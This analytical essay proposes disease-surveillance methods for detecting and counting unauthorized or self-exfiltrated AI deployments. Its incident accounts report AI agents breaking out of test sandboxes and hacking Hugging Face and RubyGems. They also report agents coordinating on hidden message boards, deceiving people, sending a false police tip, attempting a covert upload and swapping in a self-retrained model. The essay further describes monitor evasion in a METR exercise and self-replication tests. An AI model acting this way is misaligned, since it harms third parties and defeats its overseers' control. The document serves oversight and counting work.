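# Detecting and Counting Unauthorized or Self-Exfiltrated AI Deployments with Disease Surveillance Methods

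## What is being searched for, and what disease surveillance offers

An unauthorized AI deployment is an AI system that runs or acts without permission from those entitled to give it. It may be caused by a person, such as a thief who copies a model or an employee who runs one without asking, or by the model itself. Finding such deployments is mostly a computer security problem, but estimating how many exist resembles a problem in epidemiology. Epidemiologists have long estimated how many people have a disease when only some of them see a doctor and only some of those doctors file a report.

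The number of cases discovered depends partly on how hard people look, so it does not measure how many exist. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which four researchers published on collusion.wiki on 4 September 2026, documented about 18,000 posts that AI agents had left on a little-used German wiki. Within a week, volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), though much of this lacked independent confirmation. "This could be like one island," said Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, one of the volunteers. Later that month, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported activity from at least 6 March, at least two months earlier than any previously known. The total rose in September because people were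 looking, even though the agents had all but stopped posting on the wiki in June.

The fourteen sites found could be nearly all that existed or only a small part. To tell which, we need to know where people looked, what kind of site they would have missed, and whether two searchers working separately keep finding the same ones.

### What a model needs in order to run

A modern AI model is a set of files containing its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model by loading them onto processors and computing a response one token (a fragment of text) at a time. Most users never have the weights. They send requests through an API, an interface to a model that someone else hosts, and get text back. The host may own its processors or rent them from a compute provider. An agent is a model that takes actions over many steps using tools such as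 a browser or a terminal. Software around the model carries out each action, returns the result to the model and prompts it for the next step.

The narrower term "self-exfiltration" means that a model copies its own weights to computers its developer does not control. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, uses another narrower term, "rogue deployment", for a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. These agents can run on the developer's own machines, so a rogue deployment need not involve copying.

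Copied weights do nothing until they are run. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) lists what a working agent needs: processors, a model, software that breaks a goal into steps, a memory store, connections to outside services, and a way to pay. The paper puts a very active agent's output at 5 million tokens a day or more. At the API prices it used, 5 million tokens a day cost about $75, or about $27,000 a year. An agent without money would need somebody else's hardware or stolen access to an account. Any of these may leave a trace with someone, such as a bill, a request log, or a network connection that the machine's owner cannot explain.

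How much of a trace an agent leaves depends on where its model runs. An agent that uses a commercial API can run from an ordinary laptop, but every step of its reasoning goes to the provider as a request, which the provider can log. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in security, open-source investigation and AI safety, and concluded that traffic to these providers is the most reliable signal, because only a few companies host the strongest models. They also found that so many legitimate programs call these APIs that one rogue agent looks like ordinary business unless its volume or timing is odd. An agent that runs wholly on its operator's own hardware, using a model whose weights anyone can download, sends no requests to a provider and generates no API bill, so it leaves almost no trace visible from outside.

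This unevenness is a serious problem for counting. An estimate based on API logs may be quite accurate for deployments that use APIs and still leave out all those that run only on someone's own hardware.

Bollinger and colleagues exclude cases in which a person deliberately directs an AI system to do harm. That exclusion is hard to apply at the start of a count, because a rented machine with a stolen model on it looks much the same to a compute provider whether a thief or the model arranged the rental. The difference becomes clear only when someone investigates. The broader term "unauthorized deployment" covers both, so a case can be counted before its cause is known.

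### Counting disease that nobody reported

Disease surveillance is the continuing collection and analysis of health data so that an authority can act on it. Much of it is passive, meaning that the authority tells doctors and laboratories which diseases to report and waits for their reports. Passive surveillance is cheap and can cover a whole country, but it misses cases that nobody notices or reports. In active case-finding, the authority searches for cases by telephoning clinics, testing a sample of the population or tracing the contacts of known patients. This finds more cases, but only in the places searched.

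AI monitoring has rough versions of both passive surveillance and active case-finding. Public incident databases mostly rely on news stories and submissions, while the volunteers who searched the web for the agents' odd names and repeated phrases were doing case-finding. The Loss of Control Observatory of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, falls between the two because it searched actively, but only through chatbot transcripts that users had chosen to post. Bollinger and colleagues report that its researchers went through more than 183,000 transcripts and identified 698 credible incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 related to scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden goals while avoiding oversight. The search could not find cases that no user had noticed or chosen to share.

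Epidemiologists also distinguish prevalence, the number of cases that exist at one time, from incidence, the number of new cases in a given period. When conditions are steady, prevalence is roughly incidence multiplied by how long a case lasts. For example, if ten unauthorized deployments started each month and each lasted three months, about thirty would exist at any moment. The total would be the same if thirty started each month and each lasted one month. A single sweep would not distinguish the two situations, although the authority should work on shutting deployments down faster in the first and on stopping them from starting in the second.

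A sweep can miss brief or intermittent cases. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which describes and tests a detector for unapproved agents on company computers, notes this problem with its own results, since real agents come and go and the share of time when a scan could recognize one has not yet been measured.

Calculating a rate from either number requires a denominator. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, point out that incident reports "without a defined population at risk" yield no rates and no valid comparisons. They therefore enrolled a defined population of 200 agents, gave each the same 18 tasks in a virtual environment, and logged every action. They found that 36% of the agents went beyond their assignment at least once, for example by searching outside the task folder or trying something the environment blocked. Unknown deployments can't be enrolled this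 way. A cloud company could still use its customer accounts as a denominator and report cases per 100,000 accounts, but no such register exists for privately owned machines.

Disease surveillance misses cases at several stages, which are usually pictured as a pyramid. All infections lie at the base, including those that never cause symptoms. Above them are the people who fall ill, then those who see a doctor, then those who are diagnosed correctly, and at the tip the cases reported to the health authority. *Under-ascertainment* is the loss of people who fall ill but never seek care, and *under-reporting* is the loss of people who seek care but are misdiagnosed or never entered in the surveillance records. *Disease Burden of 32 Infectious Diseases in the Netherlands, 2007-2011* uses these definitions, and *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons,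 Mangen and colleagues, 2014) compares methods of measuring both.

If a case has probability *x* of passing from one level to the next, multiplying the count at the upper level by 1/*x* gives the count at the lower level. *The burden of legionnaires' disease in Belgium, 2013 to 2017* uses this method to get from reported cases of a severe form of pneumonia to all cases with symptoms. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of the people who fall ill see a doctor, that doctors recognize 40% of those cases, and that they report 80% of the cases they recognize. The multipliers are 2, 2.5 and 1.25, and their product is 6.25, so 160 reports would represent 1,000 sick people. Errors in the multipliers also multiply, so if doctors really recognize only 20% of cases, the same 160 reports represent 2,000 sick people.

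Lyme disease, a bacterial infection spread by ticks, is a real example of a gap of about that size in the United States. It became nationally notifiable in 1991, and states and other jurisdictions now report more than 80,000 cases a year to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. CDC's *Lyme Disease Surveillance and Data* also estimates from insurance claims that 476,000 people receive treatment for it each year, or about six for every reported case. The ratio is rough because doctors sometimes treat people on suspicion who turn out not to have the infection, and because the two figures may not cover the same years.

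The smaller figure also depends on how cases are defined. CDC's *Surveillance for Lyme Disease After Implementation of a Revised Case Definition* explains that, from 2022, places with a high incidence of Lyme could report cases on laboratory evidence alone, without collecting clinical details. A change like that can alter the count even if the number of infections stays the same.

The Lyme example is useful for AI because the larger number came from insurance claims. Insurers process claims to pay bills, but records kept for an unrelated reason can reveal cases that the reporting system missed. Compute providers also keep billing records, which could reveal unauthorized AI deployments in the same way.

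A pyramid for AI would have every unauthorized deployment at its base. The levels above would be the deployments that leave a trace in some record, those whose trace somebody examines, those the examiner recognizes as unauthorized, and, at the tip, those the examiner discloses. The German wiki case probably stayed near the top, recognized but not disclosed, for more than two months. According to collusion.wiki's timeline, the German wiki's administrator was already deleting the agents' pages on 19 June, and visits from OpenAI-related addresses began on 21 June, but the public heard nothing until September. If OpenAI understood what it was seeing, as the four researchers believe, a duty to report might have shortened that delay, but better detectors would not have.

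Unlike bacteria, AI agents may notice surveillance and try to evade it. Agents on the wiki noticed that someone was removing their pages, and at least one of them took a step to make its messages last longer. Epidemiologists face a similar difficulty with people who inject drugs, who have good reasons to stay off official lists. The probability *x* at some level of an AI pyramid could therefore fall because someone had started to watch that level.

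### Three uses of the comparison

Several groups have proposed applying public-health methods to AI, though not all for the same purpose. Most of the work so far concerns the harms that AI systems cause. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, liken AI to pathogens because the populations involved are of unknown size, exposure is hard to measure, and reporting is uneven. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, start from the same difficulty. A raw count of incidents depends on how often harm occurs per use, how much use there is, and how readily people report it. For example, if reports double while use triples and reporting habits stay the same, harm per use has fallen by a third.

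Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate harm and exposure separately and compare the trends. Abraham and colleagues sort each type of incident into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence", which they take to mean only that evidence is lacking, to "rare and mitigated". They leave the final judgment to experts, which their results support. For self-driving cars in California, they found that the phases software inferred from a public incident database matched those from mandatory reports about as often as expected by chance.

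These methods don't transfer directly to hidden deployments. People tracking harms calculate a rate by dividing by the amount of AI in use, but nobody knows that amount for hidden deployments. Databases of agent failures don't supply it either. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of publicly disclosed cases, warns that none of its counts estimates incidence or prevalence. Its counts depend on what people publish, and an entire malware campaign gets one record, however many victims it had.

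*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) uses the term "AI epidemiology" for a different task, predicting errors in what AI systems tell professionals. Each exchange between an expert and an AI system, such as a bank officer asking whether to approve a mortgage, is recorded in eight standard fields. A second model scores whether the advice fits the bank's policy and whether evidence supports the reasons given. With enough records, researchers could look for the kinds of advice that tend to go wrong, much as doctors linked smoking to lung cancer long before anyone knew the mechanism. Tempest-Walters presents this as an analogy to epidemiology and leaves the testing of its population-level claims to later work. Jiang and Colditz followed their cohort for a similar purpose and found that the odds of an agent straying beyond its task were about twice as high once it had opened a file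 it did not need (odds ratio 1.96, 95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55). In both projects, the researchers know which systems they are studying and have access to their records.

The remaining use, counting hidden deployments, has very little literature of its own. *Signals in the Noise* is the closest in subject, but Bollinger and colleagues took their methods from intelligence work. They aim to detect cases and don't try to estimate how many they miss. They call their frameworks exploratory and untested against real incidents, and they knew of no confirmed incident when they wrote in June 2026, before the wiki became public. (The field is so small that they, Abraham and colleagues, and most of Mengesha's group all worked through the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact.) *Detecting Shadow AI* is the closest in method. It proposes running its detector silently on a pilot group of computers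 for a few weeks and reporting only totals, which epidemiologists would call a small prevalence survey. Its tests so far have used synthetic agents, and the prevalence of real ones is still unmeasured.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) contains an epidemic model of how harmful behavior spreads through conversations. Sessions become "infected" when one agent hands harmful instructions to another, and they later recover or are contained. A count of cases would need the rate at which such behavior starts spontaneously, but the paper gives only a rough stand-in from a pilot, which it says is not an estimate of the natural frequency.

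So at present, an authority could mostly just apply established methods to something they were not made for. The formulas carry over easily, but the inputs are harder to obtain. The Belgian estimate drew on national data and earlier research for the chance that a case moves up each level of the pyramid. For unauthorized AI deployments, no one has yet measured the corresponding chances that a copied model leaves a trace in a billing record, that an employee who sees the trace understands it, or that the employer then tells anyone.

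## Which deployments count as cases

To measure those chances, we must first decide what to count. Epidemiologists use a case definition, a set of written criteria for classing an event as suspected, probable or confirmed. For many infections, a suspected case has the right symptoms, a probable case also has a link to a known patient, and a confirmed case has a positive laboratory test. These levels let a health authority act on early signs while keeping unconfirmed cases separate from confirmed ones.

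To count an AI deployment as a case, an investigator has to establish that a model is running or acting and that it lacks permission. Permission is harder to establish because several parties may have a say, including the owner of the weights, the owner of the computer, the holder of the account billed for the requests, and the owner of any website or database the agent enters. An agent with permission from three of these parties can still be a case if the fourth has not given it.

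### Six categories

| Category | What happens | Whose permission is missing | Publicly confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching agent | An agent exceeds its permission while still running on its developer's computers | The developer, or the owner of a system the agent enters | Yes |
| Internal rogue deployment | Agents run on a developer's computers without human knowledge or permission | The developer | None clear |
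| Self-exfiltrated model | A model copies its own weights to outside hardware and runs there | The developer, and usually the hardware's owner | None known |
| Stolen weights | People run a model whose weights somebody stole or leaked | The owner of the weights | Yes |
| Stolen access | Someone uses another customer's API credentials | The account holder and the model's host | Yes |
| Unapproved use at work | Staff use AI tools that their employer has not approved | The employer | Mostly self-reported |

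Most of the headlines in 2026 were about overreaching agents. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes models from both developers that got out of internal tests and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Scientific American, agents also took unsanctioned actions on the open internet while attempting a cybersecurity challenge from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took a couple.

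News reports often call such events escapes, which blurs the difference between leaving a sandbox and copying out a model's weights. An agent's commands usually run in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, while the model's weights sit on other servers. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox has reached the internet, but its weights are still on the developer's machines, and the developer can switch it off. A participant in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *but have the weights left the server*, argued that copying out the weights is much harder than leaving a sandbox, partly because developers can limit how much data leaves their servers. The same participant noted that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, and others had asked for the agents' full records. Those records would help to show whether anything had tried to take the weights.

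There seem to be no publicly recorded cases of a model exfiltrating itself. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, sorts rogue activity into breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. On 9 October, Sourbut judged that the first two had already happened and that the last two were still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off. Seven weeks later, Miner (2026), in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, reviewed the year's "escape" headlines and found models exploiting weak containment, misconfigured tests, a flaw in how a coding tool trusted its host computer, and a controlled study with a decoy. None involved a model exfiltrating its own weights. Miner is one blogger sorting stories that reached the press, so the review is weak evidence about cases that nobody noticed.

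Sourbut's types describe what an agent does, so one deployment can fit more than one type. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke out of OpenAI's test environment and then broke into another company's systems. Adding up break-outs and break-ins would count these agents twice. An authority could record both actions but would need to file them under a single deployment.

The categories caused by people already have confirmed cases. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral acknowledged that a customer's employee had leaked a version of a Mistral model, which enthusiasts were by then running at home. Later that year, Microsoft sued a group that it accused of using stolen customer credentials to reach OpenAI models on its cloud service. Unapproved use at work is probably the most common category by far. In a 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting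 firm KPMG, almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy. Such violations include more than the use of unapproved tools, and survey answers are not confirmed cases, but the result suggests that unapproved use at work would make up most of a total covering all six categories. An authority should therefore publish a separate figure for each category.

### Rogue deployments inside a developer

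Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* introduced the idea of a rogue deployment and distinguished those inside a developer from those that begin after the model's weights have left it. METR later studied whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026 had the means, motive and opportunity to start an internal rogue deployment. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI.

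METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that they could not have hidden a sizeable rogue deployment from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. They were good at engineering work that is easy to check, and much weaker at stealth and at anticipating an opponent. On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish the tasks or appear to have done so. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of none that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

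One of METR's researchers also spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. But the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR thinks they would have caught the researcher almost immediately with access to them. A model doing hard tasks has to do much of its thinking in text that a monitor can read, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors in the same way.

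The assessment concerns what agents could have done in early 2026 and adds no confirmed case to the count. It is also out of date, since METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026. Such exercises are also limited as surveillance, because each company could redact non-public information about itself and could withdraw at any point, even after discovering something embarrassing, without METR disclosing it. METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

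METR's definition of a rogue deployment is also ambiguous, because "without human knowledge or permission" could refer to the agents' existence or to their activity. OpenAI started the agents that later attacked Hugging Face for a test, so it knew about and permitted their existence, but it neither knew about nor permitted much of what they did. Under the first reading they were overreaching agents, and under the second they were a rogue deployment for as long as nobody at OpenAI understood what they were doing. The first reading is narrower and works better for counting, because under the second any agent whose log nobody has read yet would be a candidate.

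### Threat models and cases

Bollinger and colleagues built two threat models, or descriptions of how an attacker might operate, for AI systems. In the first, a "power-seeking agent" escapes its developer through self-exfiltration, theft or scheming, then accumulates computers, money or labor in ways that lead to significant harm. In June 2026 they judged that this required abilities current systems had not fully demonstrated. In the second, "institutional compromise", an organization gives an agent access to important systems, such as military logistics or an energy grid, and the agent exploits or mishandles that access. This requires no new abilities. As a small example, they cite a coding agent at Amazon's cloud division that was given a routine bug in December 2025, decided to fix it by deleting and rebuilding the live system, and caused a 13-hour outage.

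The power-seeking agent fits a case definition fairly well once the requirement of significant harm is dropped. Health authorities count infected people who are not yet ill, and an authority looking for escaped models would likewise want to find them before they did any damage.

Institutional compromise fits a case definition badly because the organization invited the agent in and knows it is there. Bollinger and colleagues note that the compromise may be gradual and may never produce a distinct event to investigate, which leaves no date of onset and no way to calculate incidence. Competent investigators could also easily disagree about whether such an agent has drifted from what its owners want. Leaving these compromises out of the count is a real loss, because Bollinger and colleagues consider them the nearer-term danger. However, they also describe a point at which a compromise becomes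 countable, when the agent starts acquiring outside computing power, network access or money that nobody gave it. Such an acquisition leaves records and has a date.

### Tests of self-replication

The definition should include models that copy themselves out of a developer's systems, even if none is known to have done so, mainly because models in tests have performed many of the steps involved.

The UK AI Security Institute published an early set of such tests, RepliBench, in 2025. RepliBench divides self-replication into obtaining resources, copying out weights, installing a copy on new computers and keeping it running, and tests these abilities with 20 groups of tasks. The best model then tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. This measure is lenient,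 because a model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts has about a 52% chance (1 − 0.93<sup>10</sup>) of at least one success in ten, if the attempts are independent.

A model may also succeed at individual steps but rarely complete the whole task. In an invented example, a model with a 50% chance of success at each of four steps, and one try at each, completes all four only one time in 16. An agent that can retry a failed step will do better, unless the failure alerts someone. The institute concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. It said the full ability might arrive within a few model generations, and developers have released several since then.

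A more recent experiment, by researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions, tested a worm (a program that copies itself from one machine to the next) driven by an AI model. According to a summary on *Rogue AI Agent Tracker*, a website that scores news about such abilities, the worm broke into computers on its own in a contained network of 33 machines, copied itself between them, and did its reasoning on the processors of the machines it had captured. It therefore didn't depend on an API that a company could cut off.

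Test networks may be much easier targets than real ones, though. The people who build them decide what weaknesses to include, and usually nobody is on duty to notice an intruder, shut down a machine or question a bill. Bollinger and colleagues similarly note that models in the benchmark copied out weights "under simple security setups", and a leading developer's security is presumably stronger. METR's finding that agents could not withstand a determined shutdown also suggests that surviving may be harder than copying. So although these tests are a good reason to have a category ready for self-replicating models, they are a poor basis for estimating how many exist.

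The worm also shows why the definition should not depend on theft. Many capable models are open-weight, meaning anyone may download them. A worm carrying one would steal no weights, and the developer might not object to the copying itself. The copies would still be unauthorized, because the owners of the captured computers never agreed to run them.

### Suspected, probable and confirmed

A workable set of criteria could follow the disease model quite closely:

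- A suspected case has at least one record of activity that looks like an AI model running or acting, and a specific reason to doubt that it had permission. An unexplained bill for processors would do.
- A probable case has either two records from independent sources, such as a compute provider and a website, or one record that ties it to a confirmed case, such as a shared account. The investigator has also looked for permission and found none.
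- A confirmed case has direct evidence that a model ran or acted, such as request logs or weights recovered from a machine, and evidence that a party whose permission it needed had not given it.

Permission should count only if it was given before the activity began. Otherwise a developer could remove an embarrassing case from the record by approving it afterwards. The investigator should record the cause separately, as a model, a person or unknown.

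By these criteria, many of the 14 websites that volunteers had linked to agent activity by early September would have entered the record as suspected cases. Some would have moved to a higher level when the site's own logs matched what the volunteers had found, and others would have been removed. Published totals should always list the three levels separately.

The certainty of a case is separate from its severity. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, grades loss of control on a scale from 0 to 5. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three incidents from the summer of 2026 at Level 2, including one in which a Claude agent manipulated people during permitted testing by the UK institute. A Level 5 event might never get beyond suspected, even though it is more severe than a Level 2 event that can be fully confirmed.

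### Hard examples

An open-weight model that an anonymous person runs on their own computer is not a case, because the license allows it, the hardware is theirs, and anonymity is not a lack of permission. If the same person rents a server under a false name, the provider may have grounds to object, and the deployment could reasonably be a suspected case until the provider checks. If the person's agents then break into somebody else's systems, the deployment becomes a case whatever the license allows, because the owner of those systems did not agree. *Rogue AI* (Furze, 2026) mentions a government in the Asia-Pacific region that lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents. That incident belongs in the count, with its cause recorded so that anyone interested only in AI systems acting by themselves can filter it out if a person was directing the swarm.

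An approved agent that exceeds its task is harder to classify. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class, which led to what the outlet calls the country's first known autonomous AI hack. The man was allowed to run the assistant and his request was harmless, but the gym had not agreed to the intrusion. The assistant was working for a customer rather than in a developer's laboratory, so the category of overreaching agents has to include agents running anywhere they are allowed to run.

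The count can't include every small overreach. If straying as minor as some of what Jiang and Colditz logged is common in ordinary use, a register that included it would quickly fill with trivial cases. A sensible threshold is that the agent entered or changed a system whose owner had not given it access, or used resources that nobody had assigned to it. This rule would probably exclude Amazon's coding agent, which had access to the system it deleted. That agent did far more damage than the gym assistant, but the outage was an accident with authorized access and would fit better in a register of AI accidents.

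Some writers would reject much of this category. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that OpenAI's agents did unexpected things that nobody appears to have restricted, and that calling them rogue excuses the company. Furze finds the summer's incidents worrying but also denies that they amount to rogue AI. They may well be right about the word, but a case definition based on permission doesn't need it. OpenAI could not have given its agents permission to enter a government database, so the lack of a restriction from OpenAI doesn't show that the access was authorized. Counting the event as a case doesn't make the company less responsible for it.

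A dormant copy of stolen weights is not a deployment, because nothing is running. It should still be tracked, because whoever has it can start it at any time. Many people carry the tuberculosis bacterium without being ill or infectious, and health authorities count these latent infections separately from active disease. An AI authority could likewise keep a separate register of unauthorized copies and move an entry into the case count when a person or an AI system runs the copy. The register would be badly incomplete, because a file on a disk sends no requests and uses almost no power, which makes it hard to detect.

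Failed attempts also need their own register. Owen (2026), in *What Cohere's Qwen egress finding means for self-hosters*, reports that the AI company Cohere was running one of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models on a security task when the model tried to upload a file to a storage site in Beijing. Cohere's sandbox blocked the upload. The model had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools, and Cohere could not tell whether the cause was a deliberate backdoor or an accident of training. Counting this blocked upload with successful escapes would be misleading, but if blocked attempts became more common, an authority would want to know before one succeeded.

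### What to count

Even with all these rules, the total depends on the unit counted. Suppose a thief puts copies of a stolen model on three servers and starts it on two of them. Each of those two servers runs four instances, which are separately loaded copies of the model in memory. Each instance answers 25 agents in turn, and the agents visit 12 websites in all. This invented case could be counted as one operator, three stored copies, eight running instances, 200 agents or 12 affected sites.

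If a second person runs a single agent with a stolen API key and visits one website, stolen access accounts for half of the operators but only one of the 201 agents, or about 0.5%. It accounts for none of the stored copies, because the weights never left the host. If the first person doubles their number of agents next month, the total number of agents almost doubles, although no new operator has appeared. If an authority seizes one of the two active servers, the number of agents falls by about half and the number of operators stays at two. All of these figures are correct, so a newspaper could report a surge, a collapse or no change, depending on which it used.

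The Hugging Face attack shows the same problem with real numbers. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* reports that OpenAI was testing two models in parallel, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model, and that about 95% of the agents involved came from the internal one. Responsibility is split evenly if we count models, but about 19 to 1 toward the internal model if we count agents.

Some changes don't show up in a count of machines or instances. In controlled experiments, Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* found that a coding agent with a routine maintenance task retrained the open-weight model behind the application it was maintaining and replaced the old version with the new one. The same model powered future instances of the agent. Nobody had told the agent to train or replace anything. The number of machines stayed the same and the application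 was still approved, but nobody had approved the new model inside it. If this happened outside an experiment, it should count as one new case, starting on the day of the replacement.

The deployment is probably the most useful main unit to count. It includes all the copies, instances and agents that share an operator or, where no person is in charge, a common origin and some means of coordination. This matches METR's phrase "a set of agents" and corresponds roughly to an outbreak in epidemiology, which investigators report as one outbreak with the number of people affected. Investigators would likewise record the numbers of copies, instances, agents and affected sites as measures of a deployment's size.

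Investigators rarely see a whole deployment. A compute provider sees accounts, a website owner sees visits from certain addresses, and an API host sees requests made with a certain key. The authority might count the thief in the example as 14 cases, made up of two suspicious accounts and 12 hacked websites, until somebody worked out that they belonged together. A reasonable rule is to keep records separate until specific evidence connects them, such as a shared key or a common memory store, and then to merge them and correct the earlier totals. Early counts will therefore tend to include too many deployments for the activity that people have noticed, and they will also omit the deployments that people have missed.

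## How the cases known so far were found

Doctors often begin studying a new disease with a case series, which describes the first patients and how each one came to medical attention. A case series can't give a rate because it has no denominator, but it can show how long cases go unnoticed and who tends to notice them. We can read the incidents of 2026 the same way.

Besides the Hugging Face intrusion and the German wiki, the series includes incidents on RubyGems, urlquery.net and Arquivo.pt. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, attributed a large number of malicious packages on RubyGems, a public library of code for the programming language Ruby, to AI agents. Researchers led by the AI research group Transluce searched the records of urlquery.net, which scans web addresses for security threats and publishes many of the results,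 and of Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. They described the urlquery.net search in the September report on that service and the Arquivo.pt search in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026).

The table gives the earliest known activity, the first time anyone is known to have noticed something wrong, and the date by which the public could learn that AI agents were responsible. The figures in brackets are days since the first known activity.

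| Incident | First known activity | First noticed | Public as the work of AI agents | Who identified the agents, and how | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11 July | 13–16 July (2–5), by Hugging Face | 16 July (5) | Hugging Face, from its security alerts | OpenAI, confirmed |
| German wiki | 24 May | By 19 June (26), by the site's administrator | 4 September (103) | Four outside researchers, from the edit history | OpenAI, confirmed |
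| Other message sites | May | Unknown | 4–9 September (about 95–130) | Outside searchers, from traces on the wiki | OpenAI, mostly inferred |
| RubyGems | 5 May | 11 May (6), by a security firm | 11 September (129) | Outside searchers, from package names and contents | OpenAI, inferred |
| Urlquery.net records | 6 March | Unknown | 23 September (201) | Transluce and others, from stored scans | OpenAI, confirmed in part |
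| Arquivo.pt records | 28 May | Unknown | 30 September (125) | Transluce and others, from archived requests | OpenAI, inferred in part |
| False police tip | 18 July | Unknown date, marked as spam | 9 October (83) | Anthropic, from a review of its own tests | Anthropic, confirmed |

The median delay before the public knew is 114 days, excluding the row with only approximate dates. The Hugging Face case is the only one that became public within a week.

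These delays are probably too short, for two reasons. First, a case may have begun before its first known activity. Cable and colleagues found weaker evidence of similar agents on urlquery.net in November 2025, and if those agents belong to the same case, its delay rises from 201 days to about ten months. Second, the series leaves out every case that nobody has found yet, and the cases that take longest to find are the most likely to be missing. Epidemiologists call this right truncation. A deployment that began on 1 August 2026 and took 200 days to find would not appear until 17 February 2027. No case in the table began after 18 July, which may only mean that later ones have not been found yet.

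The true number of deployments behind the seven rows could be as low as three. The wiki, the other message sites, RubyGems and much of the activity in the two sets of stored records share names, targets or timing, so they may all belong to one deployment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from the same company but used a different message board and, according to collusion.wiki, were probably a separate swarm. The police tip would be the third.

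### The intrusion at Hugging Face

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort signals from its security software. A combination of these signals exposed the break-in. Staff then used AI systems to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. They concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but couldn't tell which model it used or who was running it.

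A victim's ability to raise an alarm depends heavily on its resources. The German wiki's operator also noticed something wrong and spent hours cleaning up, according to the man who hosts the site, but this did not alert the public. Hugging Face could count the agents' actions, but counting the agents themselves required access to OpenAI's records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in those tests.

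OpenAI had internal warnings well before the attack on Hugging Face. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the first to around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a test and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July another alert led them to a server that agents had taken over, and they shut it down. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents broke into Hugging Face's systems four days later.

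People or software inside OpenAI detected something at least three times, but nobody recognized how serious it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing the signs and failing to act on them, and OpenAI accepts that some could have triggered an earlier response. The signs came from earlier tests and training runs, and showed the behavior that led to the intrusion rather than the intrusion itself.

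Even the 19 July alert that started the successful investigation concerned activity on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face two days earlier, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies identified the operator by comparing records, and OpenAI told the public the next day.

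The public learned of the wiki case 75 days after the first visits from OpenAI-related addresses. On 26 June alone, 33 of these addresses visited. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. The company's reasons for staying silent are disputed, but the dispute matters more for reporting duties than for detection.

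### RubyGems: noticed in days, recognized in months

The RubyGems attack was noticed quickly but understood only much later. By its own account in *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, the security firm Mend.io flagged more than 120 malicious packages on 11 May. RubyGems stopped new registrations on 12 May and reopened them four days later. A board member of Ruby Central, the organization behind RubyGems, called the attack a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign", according to Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack*.

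That description was reasonable at the time. The motive puzzled security firms most, because the packages collected public information from British local government websites. The activity makes more sense as the work of agents answering research questions, but few people outside OpenAI had reason to consider that explanation in May.

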